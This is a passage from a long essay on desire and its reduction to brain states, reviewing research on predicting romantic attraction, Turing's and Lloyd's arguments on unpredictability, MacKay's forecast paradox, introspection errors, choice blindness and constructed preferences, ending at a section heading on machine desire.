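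Dall'Aglio looks for the source of excess within the brain, which he describes as a patchwork of systems that evolved under different pressures and have conflicting priorities. Berridge's separation of wanting from liking fits this description of the brain well, since a brain with partly separate systems for the two can pursue what it doesn't enjoy. Drawing on the philosopher Adrian Johnston, Dall'Aglio argues that such conflicts make room for a subject that biology can't fully explain. But conflict alone doesn't take a system beyond mechanism, since a car is also in conflict when someone presses the accelerator and brake together. Dall'Aglio also concedes that no defender of neuropsychoanalysis has satisfactorily answered Blass and Carmeli's criticisms.

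De Vos (2024), in *Lacanian Neuropsychoanalysis Lost in Psychologization*, thinks that Dall'Aglio has conceded too much to neuroscience. He argues that brain researchers never observe the brain in neutral terms, because they rely on psychology's categories to say what its activity is for. For example, researchers saw rats approach a rod and interpreted this as "wanting", but they didn't see wanting in the amygdala itself. De Vos is right that they had to interpret the behavior, but their interpretation could still have been wrong. It would have looked much less plausible if the rats had ignored the rod's sound and refused to climb over the block. De Vos believes that any attempt to test the Lacanian subject like this would turn psychoanalysis into another psychology. Ruling out such tests protects the Lacanian subject from neuroscience, but it also leaves little reason for anyone else to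 believe in it.

Van Gogh's paintings are a poor example for Blass and Carmeli's argument. Some of his yellows have turned brown because the pigment, chrome yellow, reacts to light. A critic who didn't know this might see gloom in a patch that Van Gogh painted bright yellow. Knowing the chemistry can rule out an interpretation, though it can't establish what the painting means. Similarly, an analyst might trace a patient's gambling to guilt about his father. If the gambling began soon after the patient started a new drug and stopped when his doctor withdrew it, guilt is at most part of the explanation.

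Blass and Carmeli are still right that a brain scan taken at one moment leaves out most of what a desire is about. The drug doesn't determine why one patient gambles and another shops. According to MDedge, patients with a family history of gambling problems had about twice the odds of a compulsive problem, so the patient's history matters. But that history consists of causes as well as meanings. A reductionist can include the father's loss of his house in the explanation, but must look beyond the brain to do so.

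The evidence therefore refutes the argument that a mechanism can't produce excessive wanting. It doesn't prove that a desire *is* a brain state, since a dualist could still say that the electrode changes a desire in the soul.

No one has done a comparable experiment on the excess that most interested Lacan, a wanting that returns after every satisfaction because it depends on other people's words. Compulsive gambling and shopping may come closest to this kind of wanting. Both involve money, which has value only because other people accept it, and dopamine drugs can cause either compulsion.

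## Whether unpredictable desire escapes explanation

Doctors know that dopamine drugs make compulsive gambling more likely, but they can't predict which patients will start to gamble. People who deny that desire is hardwired sometimes treat failures like this as a sign that desire isn't a mechanism. Their argument depends on how inaccurate predictions of desire are, and on whether a failed prediction shows anything about what a desire is.

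### Predicting who will want whom

Many matchmaking companies claim they can predict from questionnaires which two people will "click". Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested this on 350 single students in two groups. Each student filled in a half-hour questionnaire about personality, values, well-being and what they wanted in a partner, which yielded 182 measures in one group and 112 in the other. A week or two later, each went on four-minute dates with about 12 people of the opposite sex. After each date they rated, from 1 to 9, how much they liked the other person, how attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes to them.

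The researchers split each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5. Anna gives her dates 6 on average, so she is 1 point keener than average. Tom receives 4.5 on average, so he is half a point less popular than average. From these averages alone, we would expect Anna to give Tom 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5. If she gives him 8, the remaining 2.5 points are her desire for Tom in particular, which is the part matchmakers are paid to predict.

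Joel and colleagues predicted each part from the questionnaires using random forests, a machine-learning method that builds thousands of decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions. The method can find combinations of traits that the researchers hadn't specified in advance, such as outgoing women appealing mainly to men with low self-esteem. The researchers tested each tree on data they hadn't used to build it.

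| Part of the rating | Share of all variation in ratings | How much of that part the method predicted |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires dates in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How desirable a person is to dates in general | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| One person's desire for another in particular | 31–36% | −5% to 1% |

The rest of the variation was measurement error. A negative percentage means the method did worse than guessing the average for every couple. People who thought themselves attractive tended to be popular, and people who expected to be choosy tended to be choosy. But the method could not predict particular desire, the largest of the three parts. When the researchers trained it on one group and tested it on the other, its predictions of particular desire had almost no correlation with the real ratings (−0.06 for men and 0.02 for women).

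The method doesn't seem to be at fault. It found combinations of traits that the researchers had planted in artificial data. It also predicted 16 to 29 percent of particular desire from what people reported just after each date, most of all from whether they had felt chemistry. This shows that particular desire isn't just noise, but it is hardly a forecast, because reporting chemistry is nearly the same as reporting desire.

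The result counts only against predicting desire from questionnaires. The method used no photographs, voices or brain scans. The students were also nearly all about the same age. In a more varied group, age, religion or social background might have predicted some of the matches.

### Larger samples and better measurements

In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2024), Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner. Participants then rated their partner, or a potential partner if they were single, on the same traits and reported how much they desired that person. Nearly everyone wants a loyal partner, so a match on loyalty is weak evidence of personal taste. The researchers therefore removed the average answers before measuring how well each person's ideals matched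 the partner.

People desired partners more when they fitted their own ideals, but the correlation was only 0.19, so fit accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in desire. When the researchers also included how well the partner fitted the *average* person's ideals, this general fit had about three times as much weight as personal fit. Knowing only what people usually want would therefore predict someone's desire better than knowing only what is distinctive about that person's ideals.

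In a separate group, participants described their ideals about three and a half months before they rated anyone. Among those who had since found a partner, a closer match with their earlier ideals was still associated with stronger desire (0.24), but among those who were still single, the two were almost unrelated (0.01). The first result suggests that people don't simply rewrite their ideals to suit whoever they end up with. It doesn't show that ideals can predict whom people will meet and want, because participants judged their partners' traits after getting to know them, and being in love may have made those judgments more favorable.

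The same data bear on Buss's sex differences. Evolutionary psychologists had predicted that earning potential would matter more to women than to men. Women did say it mattered much more to them, by 0.71 standard deviations, but a partner's earning potential was about equally related to how much women and men desired that partner (0.28 and 0.27). The comparison is limited because people rating a partner have already ruled out anyone they would never have considered.

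For single traits, such as wanting an ambitious partner and having one, the average effect of a match was only 0.04. Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,475 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the speed-dating study could have missed many real effects. Joel and colleagues had raised this possibility and suggested that their field copy geneticists, who use very large samples to find tiny influences. Larger samples might well make a little prediction possible. But the geneticists' scores still predict very little about any one person's sexual behaviour, and larger dating studies could have the same limit.

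Information from the meeting itself helps more. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating and romantic interest* split desire after a first date into the same three parts, and particular desire helped predict what happened later. *A Critical Review of the Literature Regarding the Selection of Long-Term Romantic Partners* describes a study that followed 208 single people and 1,065 potential partners for seven months. Participants' opinions of a particular person explained more of their interest than their own personalities did. In established relationships, however, *Machine learning meets partner matching* found that people's own traits provided nearly all the power to predict relationship quality. Their partners' traits and the similarity between them did not improve the predictions, though the sample may have been too small to detect small effects.

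Researchers can also measure bodies instead of asking questions. *Bio-behavioral synchrony is a potential mechanism for mate selection in humans* reports that looks accounted for 24.7 percent of the variation in a couple's mutual interest after a date. Adding the synchrony of their movements and of their skin's electrical activity raised this to 56.4 percent. That figure describes how well a formula fitted past dates, and attraction may have caused the synchrony. Still, it suggests that some of what questionnaires miss can be measured in the body.

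Joel went further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*, concluding that meeting someone involves a shared experience nobody can predict. That may be true in practice. Suppose Anna warms to Tom because he spills his drink and laughs at himself. Nobody could have predicted this from a questionnaire, but both the spill and her response had causes.

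### Small differences that grow

A process can follow an exact rule and still defeat nearly every forecaster. Suppose a man's keenness on a woman is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and that each meeting changes it to

4*x*(1 − *x*).

A lukewarm man becomes keener, while one who is already very keen gets scared and cools off. Two such men might start with levels of keenness of 0.3000 and 0.3001, a difference that no questionnaire could detect.

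| Meetings | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

After 14 meetings, one man has almost lost interest and the other is almost as keen as he could be. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who knew a man's starting value exactly could calculate all the later ones. But the rule makes small differences in starting values grow, which mathematicians call *sensitivity to initial conditions*. On average, a small difference roughly doubles at each meeting. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend a useful forecast by only about ten meetings, since ten doublings multiply a difference by 1,024.

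Some predictions are still possible. Over a long series of meetings, men who follow this rule typically spend about half their time above 0.5, so a forecaster could know how often they are keen without knowing when. Doctors similarly know how common gambling is among their patients, but not which patients will gamble.

The rule is invented, and nobody has shown that attraction follows anything like it. But Joel and colleagues suggest that attraction may be more like an earthquake than a chemical reaction. Seismologists can't predict when the next earthquake will happen, but they still think earthquakes are nothing more than moving rock.

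### Turing on surprises and rules

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered a version of the argument from unpredictability in 1950, when he defended the idea that machines might think. Some critics argued that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything people do. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that turns on both lights at once.

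Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case, but he replied that the critics had confused rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, which apply to their bodies whether they know it or not. His example of such a law was "if you pinch him he will squeak". Physical laws may determine what a driver does at the faulty lights even if the driver has no rule for them.

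The critics could answer that nobody has found laws of this kind for most human behaviour, but Turing pointed out that failing to find laws doesn't show that there are none. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. The program followed strict rules, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried. Someone studying only those outputs would be in much the same position as Joel and colleagues, whose random forests were trained on the students' answers and ratings but not on the process that connected them. Turing's example shows that a run of failed predictions is poor evidence that human desire doesn't follow laws, though it doesn't prove that it does.

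Turing gave a related reply to the claim, developed from a remark by Ada Lovelace, that a machine can never surprise anyone. In 1843, Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But a person can know all the rules of chess and still be surprised by the next move. By the same reasoning, a woman who surprises her friends by marrying a man she used to mock hasn't shown that her desires lack a mechanism.

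### Waiting for one's own decision

More calculation can't always remove the surprise. In the 1930s, Turing proved that some questions about programs can't be solved by any general method, even for someone who can read the whole program. The best known is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any program would stop on any input. A programmer could use it to build a contrary program that takes any program's text and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program then loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops at once if the result is "never stops". When given its own text, the contrary program does the opposite of the checker's result, so no such checker can exist.

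In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies this to decisions. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate whatever process a person uses to decide. It follows that no general method can tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision, let alone which one. But real deciders have deadlines, and if silence at the deadline counts as a no, a method can always find the answer by simulating the decider until then. Lloyd also argues that no general method can always find the answer as quickly as the decider does.

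A small table shows why.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Reversing the answers in bold gives no, yes, no. A decider with these answers disagrees with Decider 1 on question 1, Decider 2 on question 2 and Decider 3 on question 3, so it can't be any of them. The same argument extends to an endless table of every decider that finishes within the time limit. If some method could predict all of them within that limit, a new decider could use the method, reverse the answers on the diagonal and still finish in time. The new decider would then be in the table, but it would have to disagree with itself on the question with its own number, which is impossible. So any method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting.

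Lloyd shows that the same holds for a decider that tries to predict itself. It has no general shortcut to its own decision, and he thinks this explains why people feel free whether or not their decisions are determined. He argues that the result also applies to a phone's operating system, which constantly decides which programs get memory.

The theorem is weaker than some of Lloyd's own statements of it, and it leaves room for a great deal of prediction, especially by other people. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the person deciding. But he also recalls lunches with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible and always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. She could do this without a method for predicting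 all deciders, because she had to predict only one man in one restaurant. The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a calculation rather than the time they take, so a fast enough computer could simulate a slow decider and finish first.

### Porridge or prunes

Lloyd's wife could have spoiled her forecast by announcing it. Donald MacKay, a British neuroscientist, built an argument about free choice on this possibility in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* He imagines an observer who knows every detail of a man's brain and surroundings just before the man chooses between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If the brain is deterministic and the observer keeps quiet, he can forecast the choice correctly. But if he hands the man a note that says "porridge", reading it changes the man's brain, so the forecast is based on a state that no longer exists. If the observer revises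 the note to allow for this effect, the revised note has its own effect, which he must also allow for, and so on without end.

MacKay argued that even if physics determines a voluntary act, no forecast of it stays valid once it reaches the person who has to choose. He used this to distinguish voluntary acts from involuntary ones such as sneezing, since a man who learns that he is about to sneeze will sneeze anyway.

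The regress sometimes ends. MacKay (1959), in *Man as a Mechanism*, accepts that a scientist could work out how the excitement of reading a forecast would affect a man's breathing, and write down a rate that would be correct once he had read it. A forecast of what a man will choose for breakfast can also be correct after he reads it. A man who hates prunes will choose porridge whatever forecast he reads, so the forecast "porridge" is correct. An obliging man will make either forecast come true. Only a contrary man, who does the opposite of whatever he reads, makes every forecast false.

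MacKay's subtler version doesn't depend on contrariness. *MacKay vs. Cramer* (MacKay, 1986) explains that a man's future is inevitable for him only if there is a complete forecast of his brain that he would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, even if nobody ever shows it to him. If the forecast describes his brain as it will be if he never hears of it, he would be wrong to believe it, because believing it would change his brain. If it describes his brain as it will be once he believes it, he could rightly disbelieve it, because his disbelief would make it false. No complete forecast can therefore meet both conditions, so his future isn't inevitable for him.

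MacKay's argument seems correct for a complete description of the brain, but people usually want a simpler prediction, such as "He will choose porridge," which leaves out what the man believes. If he hates prunes, he would choose porridge either way, so he would be right to believe the prediction and wrong to disbelieve it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to this choice, even though the man makes it voluntarily.

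A system doesn't need a mind to prove a forecast wrong, either. An electrician could give a garage door one button for predicting that it will open and another for predicting that it will stay shut, then wire it to do the opposite of whatever is predicted. Every forecast entered this way would be false, even though the wiring would be simple and the door's movements fully determined. Izolda Takács concludes from this sort of paradox that determinism contradicts itself. The garage door example suggests otherwise, because a neighbour who sees which button someone has pressed can predict what the door will do.

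MacKay didn't think that free choice required the brain to break physical laws. He opposed reducing decisions to brain activity for another reason, which he illustrated with a ship's signal lamp. A physicist can describe every flash without mentioning the message, but calling the signal "nothing but" flashes would leave the message out. MacKay thought that brain activity and a decision were likewise two aspects of one thing. This argument concerns what a decision is, so its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the decision.

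### What would count against reduction

Some desires may begin with events that nothing determines. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for when a radium atom will decay, and a similar event in the brain might in principle lead someone to desire one stranger rather than another. MacKay thought that such events, if they occur, might bring new ideas to mind without being sought. But the decay of an atom is entirely physical, and a desire set off by chance could be too. Lloyd adds that chance doesn't make a decision freer, since people toss a coin when they can't decide for themselves.

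Reduction is therefore compatible with unpredictable desires, since a desire can be unpredictable and still be only a physical state. Forecasters may know too little, small differences may grow, the calculation may take too long, the forecast may change what it describes, or physical chance may intervene. Paul's claim that parents can't foresee what they will care about after having a child is compatible with reduction too.

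Desires that varied while everything physical stayed the same would count against reduction. If two men had identical brains, bodies, histories and surroundings, but at the same moment one wanted porridge and the other wanted prunes, the difference between them would have to be nonphysical. Or if the known physical causes gave a man an even chance of reaching for either bowl each morning, but he chose porridge four times out of five over thousands of mornings, something else would seem to be influencing his choice. Nobody has observed either case. The speed-dating studies are far from showing one, because their questionnaires left out almost everything physical about the participants.

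Davidson held that desires are physical events but that no strict laws link them to types of brain state. This view is harder to test. Failing to predict desires is only weak evidence for it, since an observer would also have failed to find the strict rules in Turing's program. Predicting averages hardly counts against it, because Davidson allowed for rough generalizations. Nobody has ever had complete knowledge of even one person's brain, so we don't know whether such knowledge would let someone predict that person's desires.

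## How well people know what they want

Nobody can yet read a person's desires from their brain, and asking people what they want may not be reliable either. Spinoza thought that people know their desires but not what causes them. Psychologists have since found that people are often wrong about why they chose something, and sometimes seem wrong about what they like. It is less clear whether these people overlooked a desire they already had or had no definite desire until somebody asked.

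### Wrong reasons for a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before choosing. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

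Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the likely causes of their choices, much as a stranger would, rather than observing them. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers may have been relying on a general belief about sad stories. Language models' reports about themselves raise a similar worry, because the models learned from human writing how people usually explain their choices.

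These experiments show effects on groups, so the explanations that individuals gave may often have been right. In one, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, here "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent on average. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected word would have given it anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were no better than the students at guessing what would have an influence.

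*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested the wrong thing, because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and chose the last because it felt silkiest, without knowing that it felt silkiest because it came last. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. Their experiments therefore support both parts of Spinoza's claim, that people are conscious of their desires and ignorant of the causes.

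### Knowing what matters to oneself

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. For example, someone who nearly always chose the bigger home, whatever its kitchen was like, must have given size a large weight.

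For choices between homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one sample and 0.86 in another. About half of the renters had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding those renters still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. For choices between real films, the average correlation was 0.57.

People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to estimate the weights accurately. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices didn't show. The team also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their guesses averaged 0.44.

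Participants were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the features, such as whether they had considered only the most important one. Between 35 and 47 percent got this completely right, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing. The task also helped them by listing every feature and telling them to pay attention to how they chose. Such a list would not have included a stocking's position on the table. People apparently know fairly well which features of a thing they care about, but know much less about how the situation influences them.

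### Defending a face they hadn't chosen

Some experiments suggest that people may not even know what they have just chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

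Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at once. Even when everything they said later is counted, they caught no more than 26 percent. They explained their choice as confidently and in as much detail when the face was one they had rejected as when it was one they had chosen. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have found this "choice blindness" in many other kinds of decision.

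However, people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the wrong one as their choice. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants could identify 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass. Many had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps, as pupils do in surprise. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants could identify only 20 of 68 such swaps.

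People are bad at remembering strangers' faces, which makes the original result harder to interpret. Someone who forgets which of two strangers they chose may still know what sort of face they like. Politeness also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

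Politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, gave 80 participants a button marked "I actually prefer the other face", so they could object without accusing anyone. The participants still accepted 77 percent of the swapped faces. Some may have changed their minds or never had a strong preference.

### Ideal partners and real ones

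People can misjudge what they want in a partner, even though they have usually thought about it for years. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Eastwick and Finkel asked 163 students about their ideals before a speed-dating event. Men said they cared more about looks, and women said they cared more about earning prospects. But once the students had met their dates, looks and earning prospects were related to romantic interest about equally in both sexes. The students' own ideals also did not predict whom they liked, either that evening or over the next month.

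A later experiment by the same psychologists and Alice Eagly suggests why. Medical Xpress' *Do you really know what you want in a partner?* (2011) reports that people preferred written descriptions of partners who matched their ideals, but the match stopped mattering once they met someone in person.

The 43-country study by Eastwick and colleagues found that ideals have a small effect on desire, so the 2008 result was too negative. It also found that people misjudge what attracts them. Both sexes, but especially women, underestimated how much looks mattered to them. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential, and men underestimated it.

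These comparisons assume that if people desire the partners they find good-looking, looks must be causing the desire. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how liking someone could instead make them seem more attractive. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version liked his appearance and accent, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that his appearance and accent had made them dislike him. If Anna finds Tom handsome partly because she already wants him, the researchers will overestimate how much his looks matter to her, and her own lower estimate may be closer to the truth.

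### Bodies and forecasts

Measuring the body may not solve the problem of unreliable reports, because bodily responses and reports can disagree. Meredith Chivers and colleagues (2010) pooled 132 laboratory studies, covering 2,505 women and 1,918 men, that compared people's reports of sexual arousal with their genital responses. The average correlation was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women.

A woman's body can respond sexually without desire, so a response she doesn't report need not be a sign of a desire she hasn't noticed. In 2005, Chivers and Michael Bailey found that women responded physically to a film of bonobos mating, although they didn't report finding it arousing. One hypothesis is that the response is an automatic protection against injury, which occurs whenever sex seems possible, whether or not the woman wants it. Some women respond physically during a rape. The devices that measure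 physical arousal also measure different things in each sex, and a man can more easily notice his own response and adjust his report to fit it. The low correlation between women's reports and their physical responses is therefore no reason to treat the responses as better evidence of what they want.

People can also be wrong about how much they will enjoy what they want. Timothy Wilson, who ran the stockings experiment with Nisbett, later studied these predictions with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In a 1998 study they ran with colleagues, young academics expected to be much happier over the next few years if they got tenure, a permanent post, than if they didn't. But among academics whose tenure had already been decided, those who were denied it were about as happy as those who got it.

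These were different people, so the comparison is indirect. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that studies of this kind also exaggerate the error. People may correctly predict how they will feel *about* losing an election, for example, but researchers often compare that prediction with how happy people later feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert rejected this explanation and defended their finding. Either way, a bad forecast doesn't show that people are ignorant of their desires. An academic who feels no happier after getting tenure had still wanted it, just as Homer wanted the chocolate bar that turned out too sweet.

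### Hidden desires and constructed ones

Either of two accounts of opacity could explain these errors. The desire may be *hidden*, meaning that it is definite before anyone asks about it but the person misses it when introspecting, or *constructed*, meaning that it becomes definite only when a question or a choice makes it so.

Freud believed that people have desires they are unaware of. In his *Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis* (1916–17), he suggested that dreamers know what their dreams mean but don't know that they know. He supported this with a demonstration he had seen in 1889 by the French doctor Hippolyte Bernheim. A man who had just woken from hypnosis said he remembered nothing of it. Bernheim insisted that he did remember, and the man gradually recalled it all. Freud thought that an analyst who perseveres can help a patient recover the meaning of a dream in the same way.

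But Bernheim could check the man's memories because he knew what had happened under hypnosis. An analyst has no such way to check a wish, and a patient under pressure may invent one. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. After persistent questioning, nearly a third said that his hint had helped. But some people had also seen him give a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited the useless one.

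The evidence for constructed desires comes mainly from research on money. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

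Many people who would rather play the safe bet still ask more for the risky one when they own both and have to name a selling price for each. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, partly by using real money, but found the same pattern. Slovic came to think that people often have no existing preference and form one when asked, using a method that suits the question. They start from the risky bet's $16 prize when setting a price, but think about the odds when choosing.

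Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for goods. They asked 55 students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

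Later experiments found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that random numbers had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which students named a price for listening to an annoying sound, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But a 2021 review that pooled 53 experiments found a moderate average effect. Arbitrary numbers probably do affect the prices people name, though seldom as much as in the keyboard experiment.

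### What would tell them apart

When people choose a safe bet but put a higher price on another bet, the reversal doesn't prove that their desires are constructed. If two thermometers disagree, the room still has a temperature, and at least one thermometer is wrong. A believer in hidden desires can say that people really want the safe bet and that asking them to name a price is a poor way to measure what they want.

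One test is whether people's choices and prices come to agree with practice, whichever question they are asked first. If they do, the desire probably already existed. If the answers instead settle wherever the first question pushed them, that question probably produced the desire. In one of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, students bid against each other over annoying sounds. Bids within each group converged, but at a level that depended on the group's arbitrary starting number. This favours the view that desires are constructed in response to questions, although the failed repetition with similar sounds is a reason for caution.

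Psychologists have also tested whether choosing something makes people want it more. For decades, they asked people to rate several things, choose between two they had rated equally, and then rate them again. People usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the other lower. But suppose a woman rates Greece and Portugal 6 each, when more precise ratings would be 6.5 for Greece and 5.5 for Portugal. She is likely to choose Greece and rate it higher next time, even if choosing changed nothing. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that researchers can avoid this problem by having people choose blind, so that their choices can't reflect existing preferences.

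*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues. Participants believed they were choosing between options that flashed by too quickly to see, but there were no real options on the screen. They later gave higher ratings to whatever they had supposedly chosen. Their ratings didn't rise when they believed a computer had chosen.

Vogel and colleagues found something similar. In some trials, their program dragged the participant's cursor to the wrong side of the screen but then showed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected it 59 percent of the time. When they saw the same pairs again, their odds of choosing the face they had first preferred were 2.6 times lower if they wrongly thought they hadn't chosen it. Ordinary swaps, without the cursor trick, had no significant effect on later choices.

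So people construct some of their likings, at least for strangers' faces and other things they hardly care about. No experiment has shown that a trick can make someone want a child or stop wanting water. Even the students in the social security number experiment agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball. They may have had a definite desire for each item without knowing how many dollars it was worth to them.

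### Knowing a desire by deciding on it

The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people often learn what they want by making up their minds. Suppose a friend asks Ruth whether she wants to go to the seaside on Saturday. She thinks about the crowded train and the cold swim, and says yes. She reaches her answer by thinking about the seaside, not by searching her mind for an existing wish. If her answer settles what she wants, she knows her desire much as people know what they have just promised. People can therefore know a constructed desire very well.

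Moran didn't claim this for urges such as hunger, which don't depend on reasons. It also fails for some wants that seem to involve reasons, because deciding settles what people intend to do more reliably than it settles what attracts them. The smoker who has decided to quit still feels drawn to the packet, and Fink's patient could sincerely resolve to love his father and still say "schnob".

Thinking about reasons can lead people away from what they like. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster tended to choose different ones from the others, and they were less happy with their posters a few weeks later. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the students already had likings that their written reasons left out. Their disappointment would be harder to explain if they had simply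 constructed a preference by reasoning.

### What each kind of opacity means for reduction

Reductionists can easily accept that people have hidden desires. A brain can contain a state that its owner can't report but that scientists might find in other ways. On Schroeder's theory this should happen often, since Juan's brain can learn from his partner's smile without his noticing. Hidden desires are a problem only for the claim that people know what they want, which reductionists don't need to defend. Freud could agree with reductionists that the wish was there before anyone found it.

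Constructed desires are a problem for nearly every theory of desire. If a woman has no preference between the two bets until someone asks, a neuroscientist who scans her brain beforehand can't find one. The reductionist can reply that her brain already disposes her to choose the safe bet and to put a higher price on the risky one, and that both dispositions are physical facts about her. But Arpaly and Schroeder compared desire to water because they expected one thing in the brain to explain all of desire's usual effects. Here, no single preference explains both her choice and her prices.

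Psychoanalysts have a similar problem, because an analyst who seems to uncover a wish may have helped to create it, and the patient's agreement wouldn't show whether the wish was there before. This should surprise Lacan less than Freud, since Lacan thought that a mother's response gives her baby's cry a meaning it didn't have before. Defenders of self-knowledge may be right that Ruth knows what she wants now, but if there was no fact about what she wanted before her friend asked, she can't discover it.

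## Arguments over whether machines can desire

If Ruth had no wish about the seaside until her friend asked, she has something in common with a chatbot, which also states a preference when asked. People increasingly credit such programs with minds, according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). But people also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, so the way they talk is weak evidence that a machine has desires. Some philosophers think existing programs have desires. Others think the programs' goals are too thin to count as desires, or that a machine lacks something a desiring subject must have. A few expect machines to go to greater excess than people do.

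### A program that planned a party

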